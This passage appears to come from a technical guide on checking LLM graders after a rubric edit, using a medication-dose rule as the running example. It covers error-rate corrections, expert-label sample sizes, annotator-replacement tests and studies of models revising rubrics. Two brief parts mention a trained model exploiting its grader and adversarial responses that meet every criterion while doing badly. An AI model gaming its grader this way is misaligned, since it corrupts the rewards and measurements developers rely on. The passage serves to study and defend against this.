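Sensitivity and specificity, like any other agreement rate, no longer apply after a rubric edit if they were measured under the old wording. Suppose sensitivity was 0.97 and specificity was 0.95, and the edit lowered specificity to 0.65 because the grader began accepting prescription doses. If the grader passes 40% of answers, the true pass rate is 38% by the old figures and 8% by the new ones.

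The formula also works only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on the labelled answers as on the new ones. A labelled set filled with near misses makes the grader look less accurate than it is on ordinary answers, so the developer should estimate both error rates from a random sample. The correction changes only the reported average. Each answer's reward still comes from the grader's uncorrected verdict, so training would continue to favour the wrongly passed doses.

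### Adding the grader's verdicts to the experts' labels

A second correction, prediction-powered inference, uses the gap between the experts' and the grader's pass rates. Suppose the grader passes 80% of 2,000 answers. Experts label a random 200 of them and pass 167, while the grader passes 160 of the same 200. The grader's pass rate is 3.5 percentage points too low on the sample, so the corrected pass rate is 83.5%. The version that Arawjo uses also gives the grader's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1. The weight falls towards 0 if the verdicts don't help to predict the experts' labels.

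The benefit depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts':

effective number of labels = expert labels ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − expert labels ÷ all graded answers))

With 300 graded answers and a ρ² of 0.4, 30 expert labels give an estimate as precise as 47 expert labels would alone. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6. Below a ρ² of 0.2, or a kappa of about 0.43, the grader adds so little that the developer might as well use only the expert labels.

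For the grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, ρ² is about 0.31 when 83% of answers deserve a pass. The 200 random labels then give the precision of about 278 answers labelled by experts alone, while 200 labels split evenly and used in Lee's formula give the precision of only about 70. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be less precise than the alternatives, and even than not using the grader. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85% before the corrected estimate can be more precise than having experts label a random sample. At 90% each, it is more precise only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though on an easier benchmark even GPT-4.1-mini was.

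Lee's formula lets developers reuse their labels when the pass rate changes. Prediction-powered inference needs labels on a random sample of the same answers whose pass rate the developer wants to know. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, prediction-powered inference became biased when the labelled answers had a different true pass rate from the new ones, while Lee's estimate stayed correct. In training, though, the kinds of answers change as well as the pass rate. If a model learns to exploit the grader, the grader's specificity falls, and old labels are then unreliable for both methods. Labelling a fresh random sample at each checkpoint is safer.

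The correction is still needed when the grader agrees closely with experts. Arawjo simulated graders with various biases and counted how often they led to a "significant" difference between identical groups, which should happen 5% of the time. For ratings on a five-point scale, these false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call almost perfect. On pass-or-fail data, a higher kappa did reduce the risk, but one simulated grader with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time. A consistent grader probably has too little random noise to hide a slight bias.

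A test on real essays had the same problem. Six models scored 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, and the researcher averaged their scores. The averages agreed respectably with human scores on 30 essays per topic (weighted kappa 0.66). But the models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), while the trained raters' scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The models had overrated one topic and underrated another. After correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31), and across 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected test raised a false alarm 5% of the time. Similarly, a developer who compares the assistant's pass rates before and after a rubric edit could see a false difference if the grader's bias has changed in between.

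Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 expert labels for each condition, meaning each version or group being compared, and never fewer than 15. The developer should choose the items at random and tune the grader on separate data. If the versions are compared on the same items, experts should label the same items in every version. Arawjo also warns against trusting 100% agreement on a sample of 30, because the correction then treats the grader as perfect. To address this, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per condition, one that the grader wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails, and disclosing them.

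### Sending experts where the grader is hard to predict

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same arithmetic into a way of planning a study. The grader judges every answer in the first stage, and experts label a random part of them in the second. The developer starts from the number of expert labels that would be needed without a grader and works out how many are needed with one:

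expert labels = graded answers × (1 − R²) ÷ (graded answers ÷ target − R²)

R² plays the same role as ρ² above. If the target is 200 labels, the grader judges 2,000 answers and R² is 0.7, experts need to label 65 answers. If the grader judges only 400, they need to label 93. Having the grader judge more answers eventually stops helping, because the number of expert labels needed can't fall below target × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

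The plan depends on an estimate of R², which normally comes from a small pilot. If the pilot gives 0.7 but the true value is 0.4, the 65 labels are equivalent to only about 106 labels instead of 200. An R² measured before a rubric edit may no longer hold, just as an old sensitivity estimate may not, so the pilot has to use the new wording. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low R².

The sampling rate can vary between answers. In Kim's example, a batch of 1,000 divides into two equal groups, one with an R² of 0.8 and the other 0.3. To match 200 expert labels with the fewest labels, the experts label about one answer in 15 from the first group and one in 8 from the second, or 94 in total. Each label is weighted by the number of answers it represents, so a label from the first group counts almost twice as much as one from the second. Because the developer sets the sampling rates and knows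 them exactly, the estimate stays valid even when the grader predicts the experts' labels badly.

Sampling the two groups at unequal rates gives a modest saving, since sampling them equally would take about 101 labels instead of 94. Kim found a reduction of up to 12.9% when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, and barely 2% when R² was 0.6 and 0.3.

For the medication rule, the answers divide naturally into those that mention a dose and those that don't. Kim's formula assumes that expert verdicts vary equally in both groups, but answers without a dose nearly all pass, so the division could save more labels than the formula predicts. The sample still estimates an average, though, and if only a few answers contain prescription doses, that average can be precise even when the experts have seen hardly any of those answers.

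### Testing whether the grader could replace one of the experts

The tests so far measure how often the grader is right. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the grader with the experts themselves, to decide whether using it is as good as recruiting another person. The test needs at least three people who have labelled a random set of the same answers, and works like this:

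1. Leave out one expert. For each answer, compare how well the grader matches the remaining experts with how well the absent expert matches them. Whichever does better scores a point, and both score in a tie.
2. Average the points over all the answers. The grader wins against that expert if its average is significantly higher than the expert's average minus a margin.
3. Repeat for each of the other experts, with a correction for running several tests.
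4. Accept the grader if it wins against at least half of the experts, which means two when there are three.

Suppose pharmacists A and C pass an answer, B fails it and the grader passes it. When B is left out, the grader matches both remaining pharmacists and B matches neither, so only the grader earns a point. When A is left out, the grader and A each match one of the remaining two, so both earn a point.

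The margin accounts for a grader costing less than human labelers. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. In their experiments on ten datasets, the best grader usually passed with fewer than 100 items at a margin of 0.2, and in half the cases with fewer than 50. At a margin of 0.1 it typically needed 100 to 150, and on three datasets no number of items was enough. They recommend 50 to 100 items for most uses.

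The margin of 0.2 is generous for a rubric edit. Suppose three pharmacists agree on all 100 answers and the grader is wrong on 10. Its average is 0.10 below each pharmacist's, well within the margin, so it passes. A grader that ignores an edit affecting 5% of answers would also pass, even with a margin of 0.1. The test can justify using a grader in general, but running it on a random sample can't show that the grader applies the new wording.

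*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, sets a tighter limit when people agree. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items, each with three human labels, and replaces one label per item with the grader's. The grader passes if this lowers agreement among the three labels by no more than a tenth of the existing disagreement. If the pharmacists' agreement is 0.90 after allowing for chance, the largest acceptable drop is 0.01. If half of the answers deserve a pass, a grader whose only mistake was to ignore an edit affecting 5% of all answers would lower agreement by about 0.03 and fail.

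The labels can also come from different people for different items, which suits a clinic where no pharmacist has time to label the whole set. In simulations with four possible labels, the test had an 88% chance of accepting a better-than-human grader with 100 items and a 98% chance with 200. Its chance of accepting a worse grader was below 5%. Pass-or-fail labels need more items. Three labels per item was the most economical panel size.

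Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets. With each model's best prompting method, 47% of the model-dataset pairs passed. One dataset contained images that also had reference labels, so they could check whether the more accurate models were the ones that passed. On that dataset, eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the humans passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

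A grader can also pass because the people it is compared with hardly agree with each other. In the simulations, a grader that answered at random began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. For an edited rubric, low agreement more likely means that the edited sentence needs rewriting.

### What 30 labels can and can't show

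The number 30 appears in several kinds of advice, but it supports a different claim each time.

| Advice | Labels | Claim they support |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome for Developers | 30 to 50 for alignment, 15 to 20 for the final test | The grader has no common, obvious fault |
| Arawjo | At least 30 random items per condition | A difference between conditions, once corrected for the grader's bias |
| Kim | 65 of 2,000 answers, if R² is 0.7 | An average as precise as 200 expert labels would give |
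| Calderon and colleagues | 50 to 100 items, at least three people | Using the grader is as good as recruiting another person, within a margin |
| Omar and colleagues | About 100 items, three labels each | The same, with a margin that depends on how much people disagree |

Thirty labels are good for finding large problems. If the grader misgrades one answer in ten, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of its mistakes. Finding one is enough reason to revise the rubric again. Chrome's guide rightly recommends 30 careful labels from a specialist over 300 from people who don't know the subject.

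Sets of 20 or 30 expert labels are a weak basis for certifying a grader. If the grader is right on 27 of 30 answers, its true accuracy could be between 74% and 97%. A grader that gets all 20 answers right on a final test could still have an error rate of 14%. The guide also sets a minimum kappa of 0.61 between experts before going further. If half the answers deserve a pass, two experts who agree on 24 of 30 have a kappa of 0.60, but the true value could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.81. A sample this small therefore can't reliably distinguish a kappa of 0.58, which misses the minimum, from one of 0.64, which meets it.

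The guide recommends bootstrapping to show that a high score isn't luck, by resampling the labelled set ten times and checking how much the scores vary. Ten resamples are far too few to estimate a 95% range. In Arawjo's simulations with fewer than 100 items, bootstrap intervals nearly always contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level. For paired pass-or-fail data, none reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. A Wilson interval is more reliable and takes one line of code.

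None of these numbers includes a minimum for changed-verdict cases, which a random sample may barely contain.

### How many experts should label each answer?

Using one pharmacist is cheapest, but the labels then include that person's habits and mistakes. Suppose the pharmacist mislabels 5% of answers at random and the grader is correct on 95%. The measured agreement will be about 90.5%, and labeling more answers will make that figure more precise without correcting it. If three pharmacists make mistakes independently, their majority vote is wrong less than 1% of the time, and the measured agreement rises to about 94%. The vote does not remove mistakes that all three make, such as applying the old rule out of habit.

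Two experts are a reasonable compromise. If they disagree, there is no majority label, but the disagreement may show that the new rubric sentence is unclear. A third pharmacist can review just the answers they disagreed on, and the developer should still report how many there were.

A budget of 200 labels can cover 200 answers with one label each, 100 with two, or about 67 with three. Extra labels help most where experts might disagree, which is on near misses and on answers whose verdict changed after the rubric edit. Ordinary answers are mostly easy to judge, so one label each is usually enough and leaves more of the budget for finding unexpected faults.

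If experts are too scarce even for that, the Chrome guide suggests having a second expert audit a small part of the first one's work and stopping to fix the rubric if they disagree. Agreement on all 30 answers in an audit shows that the two differ on fewer than about 10% of answers. The earlier suggestion that a lone expert relabel a random 10% a week later is a weaker check. With 200 answers, the expert would relabel only 20, and matching the original labels on all of them can't rule out a 14% rate of inconsistency.

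The guide also suggests using a model as the second opinion and revising the rubric if the model disagrees with the expert. After an edit, that comparison can find unclear wording, but it can bias the result if the pharmacist rechecks only the labels that differ from the grader's. Every correction then raises the measured agreement, and the cases where both were wrong stay hidden. The pharmacist should also recheck an equal number of labels on which the grader and pharmacist agreed, without knowing which are which.

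If a single pharmacist can label only 60 cases, about 30 should be cases whose verdict changed and 30 should be near misses that deserve a fail, with varied products and sentence styles in each group. If the grader gets every case right, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it errs on fewer than 10% of each kind. One wrong verdict in a group of 30 raises that limit to about 15%. Because the 60 cases aren't a random sample, the developer can't use them to estimate agreement in ordinary use and should leave that figure out of the report until a random sample is available.

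## Can models replace new expert labels?

Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, whereas almost 130,000 grader calls cost about $237 in one experiment described below. After editing the medication rule, a developer may therefore want to use models instead of pharmacists to check whether the new wording works. The developer could check whether several graders agree, have a model review the rubric, or have a model write the test cases. Researchers have compared all three methods with labels they already had. Each can find some faults in a rubric, but none can show the developer where the experts would set the boundary between passing and failing answers.

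### Agreement among several graders

When graders give different verdicts under the same criterion, its wording may be unclear. A developer could rewrite the criterion until the graders agree, without consulting an expert. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this idea on three datasets with human ratings: news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and chatbot dialogues (USR). The edits were meant to clarify the rubrics without changing their policy, so the existing ratings should still apply.

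Five graders, three from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI and Google, first judged a development sample. Han and Kim ranked the criteria by how often pairs of graders gave different verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the criteria with the most disagreement, up to half of those in each rubric and never more than five. Its input included the responses on which the graders had disagreed and the graders' reasons, but no human ratings. The five graders then scored new responses with the original and edited rubrics.

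Almost any rewriting might raise agreement, for instance by adding examples, so as a control the same editor also rewrote an equal number of criteria chosen at random from those it hadn't selected. Han and Kim also fixed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the evaluation, but recorded them in their own version-control system and not in a public registry.

| Effect of rewriting the contested criteria | News summaries | Medical conversations | Chatbot dialogues |
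|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among graders, against the original rubric | +0.069 | −0.012 | +0.027 |
| Agreement among graders, against the control | +0.074 | +0.003 | +0.007 |
| Agreement with people, against the original rubric | −0.007 | −0.023 | +0.005 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among graders. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance, but it also works for more than two raters. Agreement with people is measured differently for each dataset. After correcting for the number of tests, only the two gains in the news column were clearly more than chance. So on the summaries, the graders agreed with each other more but came no closer to the experts. The 95% interval for the change in expert agreement runs from a loss of 0.037 to a gain of 0.021, so the edits could have helped or hurt slightly.

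On all three datasets, rewriting the random criteria led to better agreement with people than rewriting the contested ones. The differences were small (0.007 to 0.022) and could be chance, but they give no reason to think that consensus brings the grader closer to the experts' view.

Han and Kim explain that an editor who sees only the graders' disagreements can tell that a criterion has several readings but not which one the experts hold. Suppose five graders split over the codeine tablets, and the editor model adds "as sold in American pharmacies" to the medication rule. The graders will probably agree after the edit, but they will all be wrong if the assistant serves British users.

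Graders can also agree on an obvious mistake. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim used a HealthBench criterion that a response meets only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which come from different companies, both passed a response that consisted entirely of questions. Haiku correctly explained why the response failed but then returned "true", apparently because it took "criterion met" to mean that the response had met the condition for failing. The medication rule also passes responses for not doing something, so graders could make the same error with it.

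The experiment was limited because the editor and three of the five graders were Claude models, and the other two graders were small. On the medical conversations, the editor rewrote only 5 of 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the test cases, so even a useful edit would have had little effect on the total. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human labels or the original labelling instructions to decide what each should mean. For the medication rule, the developer could run several graders on a large batch of answers and send the pharmacists the answers the graders disagree on, along with a random sample to find mistakes the graders share.

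### Asking a model to review the rubric

Another shortcut is to have a model read the edited rubric and fix any ambiguities or gaps. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* tested this on an artificial task, where the researchers knew every correct verdict because they had planted the flaws.

In the task, an AI agent inspects a company's cloud computing setup and reports its security weaknesses. The researchers invented 12 setups, each with two weaknesses that a report must mention and several minor ones that it may leave out. In one setup, anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files, and logging of who opens them is turned off. For each setup, the researchers wrote three correct reports and six flawed ones, 108 in total. The flaws include inventing a weakness and placing a real one on the wrong system. The grader reads a full description of the setup, a report and a rubric of yes-or-no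 criteria. A report passes only if it meets every criterion.

One flawed report for each setup leaves out a weakness that the researchers added to the description separately. Whoever wrote or revised the rubric never saw that addition, so these 12 reports test whether a rubric can catch an omission its author didn't foresee.

The researchers repeated the main experiments on two public datasets labeled by people. SummEdits supplied 146 conversation summaries, each marked as consistent or inconsistent with its conversation. RAGTruth supplied 160 answers and news summaries, half of which contained claims marked as unsupported by the source.

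Rubrics varied widely in strictness. On a subset of 72 reports, 96% to 98% of the correct reports passed under criteria that a researcher wrote by hand. Only 2% to 8% passed under criteria that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from the same descriptions, mainly because those criteria required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on how to fix each weakness. Switching from one Claude grader to another changed these figures by only a few points.

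When a response has to meet every criterion, small errors also add up. If ten criteria each wrongly fail 5% of good responses, and the errors are independent, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of good responses pass. On the full set of reports, allowing one failed criterion raised the share of correct reports that a model-written draft rubric passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. Allowing one failure would be dangerous for the medication rule, because an answer with a prescription dose could pass by meeting all the other criteria.

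The researchers then asked models to review two rubrics for ambiguity, gaps and criteria that another grader might misread. One was the hand-written rubric. The other was a model's draft that Opus had revised after seeing 36 labelled reports. After four rounds of review, the results were:

| Reviewer | Correct reports passed, hand-written rubric | Unforeseen omissions caught, rubric revised with labels |
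|---|---|---|
| Before review | 97.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, two attempts | 5.6% and 11.1% | 25.0% and 8.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Opus, keeping the number of criteria fixed | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus, allowed only to delete or merge criteria | 100% | 100% |

The reviewers made the hand-written rubric too strict by adding their own idea of a good report. In Opus's final version, 13 criteria required advice on fixing the weaknesses, up from one at the start. A model reviewing the medication rubric might similarly add a sensible-sounding criterion such as "The response tells the user to consult a pharmacist", and the 200 mg answer that the developer had just decided to allow would then fail.

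In the other rubric, the labels had led to an open-ended question asking whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the setup. Opus deleted this question in nearly every setup and called it vague in one note. Sonnet turned it into a closed list of the items it expected. Haiku wrote the expected answer into the criterion in several setups. All three changes made the rubric look more precise but weakened its ability to catch omissions that nobody had listed.

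The models deleted 186 criteria across all the reviews. Of these, 78 had each been the only criterion to catch at least one flawed report, and just two had ever contributed to failing a correct report.

The human-labelled datasets gave similar results. One round of unrestricted review by Opus cut the share of consistent summaries that passed on SummEdits from 78.4% to 54.9%, and the share of well-supported responses that passed on RAGTruth from 71.4% to 46.4%. Restricting the reviewer to deleting and merging criteria was much safer, but it still reduced the SummEdits figure to 70.6%, because the merged criteria were longer and required more at once.

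All the graders, rubric-writing models and reviewers in the study were Claude models. Reviewer models from other companies might add different requirements or do less damage. The samples are small, with 36 correct reports in the artificial task, but a fall from 97% to 6% is far too large to be chance.

### Tests that a model writes

Test cases might reveal a bad rubric even if a model's review doesn't. In the cloud-security study, researchers tried this on the model-written draft rubric that passed only 5.6% of correct reports. The model wrote 72 test reports, each with an intended verdict. A grader applied the rubric to them, and the model revised the rubric wherever the grader's verdict differed from the intended one.

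The two verdicts matched on 71 or 72 of the 72 reports in every round, but after three rounds the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. The model had written its passing reports to its own standard, so they included the advice on fixing weaknesses that the rubric wrongly required. The tests therefore measured only whether the rubric matched the model's idea of a good report.

A single revision based on 36 labelled reports raised the figure to between 80.6% and 83.3%, and the rubric still caught every flaw it had caught before. Those percentages include the four setups that supplied the labels. On the other eight, the figure was 75.0%, which is a fairer estimate of what Opus learned from the labels. Opus had to work out the standard from one pass-or-fail label per report, without written reasons.

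The researchers designed the labels in this task themselves, although they told Opus that security analysts had supplied them. The public datasets have real human labels. On RAGTruth, a revision based on 48 labelled responses raised the share of good responses passed from 42.9% to 71.4% on 112 other responses, while the share of bad responses caught barely changed, from 91.1% to 89.3%. On SummEdits, where the draft was already closer to the human standard, a revision based on 46 labels raised the share of good responses passed only from 72.5% to 78.4%. A model can therefore do much of the rewriting once people have supplied some verdicts.

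Model-written tests can improve a rubric when they are designed to find bad responses that pass. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a response that meets every criterion but does the task badly. The same model, acting in separate roles, then confirms the flaw and repairs the rubric so that the response loses marks. Across nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was already marked as better, the repaired rubrics gave that answer the higher score in 77.1% of pairs on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly.

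The results are compatible because the two tests measure different things. Yang and colleagues looked for gaps that let bad answers pass, but the problem with the cloud-security draft was that it failed good work. Their measure also compares two answers to the same question, so if a rubric makes an unnecessary demand that neither answer meets, both lose the same marks and the better one can still score higher. Their method could help the developer find gaps in the medication rule, such as passing an answer that recommends the right tablet every hour. A pharmacist would still have to decide which answers deserve to fail.

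### Why accuracy can hide an over-strict rubric

Developers often build test sets by planting errors in good responses, so most cases should fail. On these sets, an over-strict rubric can look better than a sound one. The table compares the hand-written rubric from the cloud-security study with the model's draft.

| | Hand-written rubric | Model's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports passed | 97.2% | 5.6% |
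| Flawed reports caught | 83.3% | 98.6% |
| Accuracy if half the reports are flawed | 90% | 52% |
| Accuracy if 90% of the reports are flawed | 85% | 89% |

The first two rows are sensitivity and specificity, and accuracy is their average, weighted by how many reports of each kind the set contains. When 90% of the reports are flawed, accuracy depends almost entirely on catching flaws. Raw agreement has the same weakness when one verdict is much more common. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately avoids this problem.

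### Rules for accepting an edit

If a model proposes edits to a rubric, the developer needs a way to reject harmful ones. The researchers compared four rules for doing this, two of which require knowing how much each criterion contributes to the rubric's verdicts.

Counting how many flawed reports a criterion fails isn't enough. If three criteria all fail the same report, deleting any one of them changes nothing. The researchers instead divide each failed report equally among the criteria responsible:

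share = 1 ÷ number of criteria that failed the report

Each share counts as credit if the report deserved to fail and as blame if it deserved to pass. The equal split is an example of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. If we add the criteria to an empty rubric in random order, the report's verdict changes to "fail" when we add the first responsible criterion, and each responsible criterion is equally likely to be first.

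The researchers illustrate the calculation with four criteria, A to D, and five responses:

| Response | Correct verdict | Criteria that failed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | A | A gets 1 credit |
| 2 | Fail | A, B | A and B get ½ credit each |
| 3 | Fail | B, C, D | B, C and D get ⅓ credit each |
| 4 | Pass | D | D gets 1 blame |
| 5 | Pass | None | None |

A has 1.5 credits, B has 0.83, C has 0.33, and D has 0.33 credits and 1 blame. The credits add up to 3, the number of bad responses caught, and the 1 blame is for the one good response wrongly failed.

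Deleting A would let response 1 pass, because only A fails it. The researchers call this a unique catch. Deleting D would correctly let response 4 pass, and response 3 would still fail because of B and C. Deleting either B or C alone would not change any verdict. But deleting B, C and D together would let response 3 pass, so the developer has to recalculate after each deletion.

The method needs only one expert label per response because the grader already gives a verdict on each criterion. It assumes those verdicts don't depend on which other criteria are in the prompt. That was roughly true here. Putting a criterion in a longer or shorter rubric changed 2.1% to 3.5% of its verdicts, and rerunning the same rubric changed up to 3.2%. In the study of interference between criteria described earlier, the open model Qwen3-32B changed about 11% of its verdicts, so a developer should check this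 assumption before using the method.

The four rules were:

- **Regression test:** accept the whole revision unless it loses two or more correct verdicts of either kind on the old labelled reports, or misses an unforeseen omission that the rubric used to catch.
- **Freeze:** don't let a model delete or rewrite any criterion that came from a person or from labels, and block new criteria that fail more than half of all reports. This rule needs no labels when the model revises the rubric.
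- **Credit and blame:** block the deletion of any criterion with a unique catch, any new criterion with blame, and any rewrite that loses a unique catch or fails another good report.
- **Freeze plus credit and blame:** apply both of the last two rules.

The researchers tested each rule on ten of the review runs, leaving out the two in which Opus could only delete or merge. They measured the results on the eight setups that hadn't supplied labels for the regression test.

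The regression test rejected every revision in nine of the ten runs. In the remaining run, it accepted Sonnet's edits to the hand-written rubric because they changed no verdict on the labelled reports, which came from four setups. On the other eight setups, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 95.8% to 70.8%. Each setup had its own criteria, so the labels couldn't test the criteria for those eight. A developer has the same problem if the labelled answers are all about painkillers and the edit also changes verdicts on cough medicine.

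Freezing protected the open question about other weaknesses, but it let in new criteria that wrongly failed a minority of reports. In one run, the share of correct reports that passed fell to 83.3%. Credit and blame blocked most of the excessive requirements but couldn't protect the open question. Only one report in each setup showed that the question was useful, and the researchers excluded a report's own label when deciding how to grade that report. Without that label, the question appeared useless, so the rule allowed models to delete it. The share of unforeseen omissions caught fell to between 25% and 50%.

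The combined rule kept nine of the ten runs within five points of their starting quality. In the tenth run, Sonnet had rewritten the open question so heavily that the software treated the new version as an addition instead of a change to a frozen criterion. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3%.

The rules were less reliable on the human-labelled datasets. The table gives the share of good responses that the rubric passed after two rounds of free review by Opus.

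| Rule | RAGTruth | SummEdits |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 71.4% | 78.4% |
| Accept every edit | 48.2% | 58.8% |
| Regression test | 71.4% | 58.8% |
| Freeze | 53.6% | 62.7% |
| Credit and blame | 58.9% | 64.7% |
| Freeze plus credit and blame | 71.4% | 68.6% |

On SummEdits, the regression test accepted a harmful revision because it used the same labelled summaries that had been used to develop the rubric. The revised rubric still did well on those summaries, and most of the damage appeared on others.

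The researchers recommend the combined rule for routine revisions and a regression test on fresh labels as a final check. They also advise keeping at least two labelled examples of every rare flaw, so that a criterion's value doesn't depend on a single report. When they repeated part of the test with Haiku and Opus as graders, the combined rule again stayed close to the starting quality. That result doesn't show that the rule would work with graders from other companies.

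### Predicting an edit's effect

*RubricWorld*, which edits rubrics for grading student work, is designed to reduce the number of edits that need a full test. It begins with one kind of error, such as essays that the grader scored 4 or higher and people scored 3 or lower. A model proposes five small edits. A predictor trained on the measured effects of earlier edits then estimates how many wrong decisions each edit would correct and how many right ones it would make wrong. The grader tries only the most promising edit, which is kept only if it passes a final check on unused human-scored answers.

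The predictor also takes the current rubric into account, because the same edit can have opposite effects in different rubrics. In one illustration, an edit corrected 41 answers and harmed 10 when it followed one earlier edit, but corrected 7 and harmed 23 when it followed a different one. A developer who tests the medication exception and then edits another criterion in the same prompt can't assume the first result still holds.

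The predictions were too inaccurate to replace the human scores. For rubrics the predictor hadn't seen, its estimate of the share of errors corrected was wrong by 24.6 percentage points on average, and its estimate of the share of right decisions broken was wrong by 19.8 points. The researchers compared three ways of accepting edits to an essay rubric, with gpt-5-mini as the grader:

| Basis for accepting an edit | Right decisions broken | Agreement with human scores |
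|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 14.2% | 41.2 |
| Measured result on human-scored answers | 7.8% | 46.0 |
| Measured result, allowing for sampling error | 3.2% | 45.1 |

Agreement here is weighted kappa multiplied by 100. The strictest method slightly reduced agreement but broke fewer than a quarter as many decisions as relying on predictions did.

That method requires statistical confidence that the edit corrects at least 80% of the errors it targets and breaks no more than 8% of the right decisions. In an example with three score boundaries, each edit needs at least 73 new labels, 20 for answers that the grader had wrong and 53 for answers that it had right. All 20 have to improve, and none of the 53 can get worse. A pass-or-fail criterion has only one boundary, so the minimum falls to 62 labels, 17 for wrong answers and 45 for right ones. If the grader is wrong on 10% of ordinary answers,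 finding 17 errors would take about 170 labels.

The system saves grader calls more than expert time. For the essay dataset, the researchers set aside 1,500 human-scored essays for the final checks, in addition to 400 for training and 150 for tuning. A developer making a single edit would also have no history of earlier edits to train a predictor on.

The overall gains were large in some tests. On the essays, scored from 1 to 6, the share of gpt-5-mini's scores that exactly matched the human ones rose from 18.2% with the original rubric to 46.7%, while the best competing method reached 24.1%. More than half of the scores still differed from the human ones, and competing methods did better on some short-answer tests. The edits that the predictor chose corrected only 16.2% of their target errors on average, far below the required 80%, so it is unclear how many met the strict standard. The evidence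 covers only educational grading.

### What old labels can still do

All of these checks treat the existing labels as correct. A policy change makes some of those labels wrong, but you can tell which ones to keep by whether the edit made the rubric stricter or more lenient.

| Old label | Edit that only loosens the rule | Edit that only tightens the rule | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Still right | Needs relabelling | Still right if the policy is unchanged |
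| Fail | Needs relabelling | Still right | Still right if the policy is unchanged |

The medication exception only loosens the rule, so the old pass labels remain correct. Suppose the developer has 200 old labels for the rule, 120 passes and 80 fails. The developer can use the 120 passes to check whether the edit has made the grader worse. If the grader passed 118 of those answers with the old text and 105 with the new text, the new sentence has made it fail answers that it should pass. The pharmacists need to reread only the 80 fails, provided that their standards haven't changed since they first labelled the answers.

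The 120 passes can't show whether the grader applies the exception, because a grader that ignored the edit would repeat its old verdicts. The 80 fails may include few packet doses, so the developer still needs new labels on answers written to test the exception.

Old labels can also make an automatic acceptance rule block the intended edit. Under the old wording, the pharmacists marked the 200 mg ibuprofen answer as a fail, and the dose rule was the only criterion that failed it. The credit-and-blame rule would credit the old sentence with a unique catch and reject the new sentence for missing it. Once a pharmacist changes that label to "pass", the same calculation counts the fail against the old sentence, which removes the reason to block the edit.
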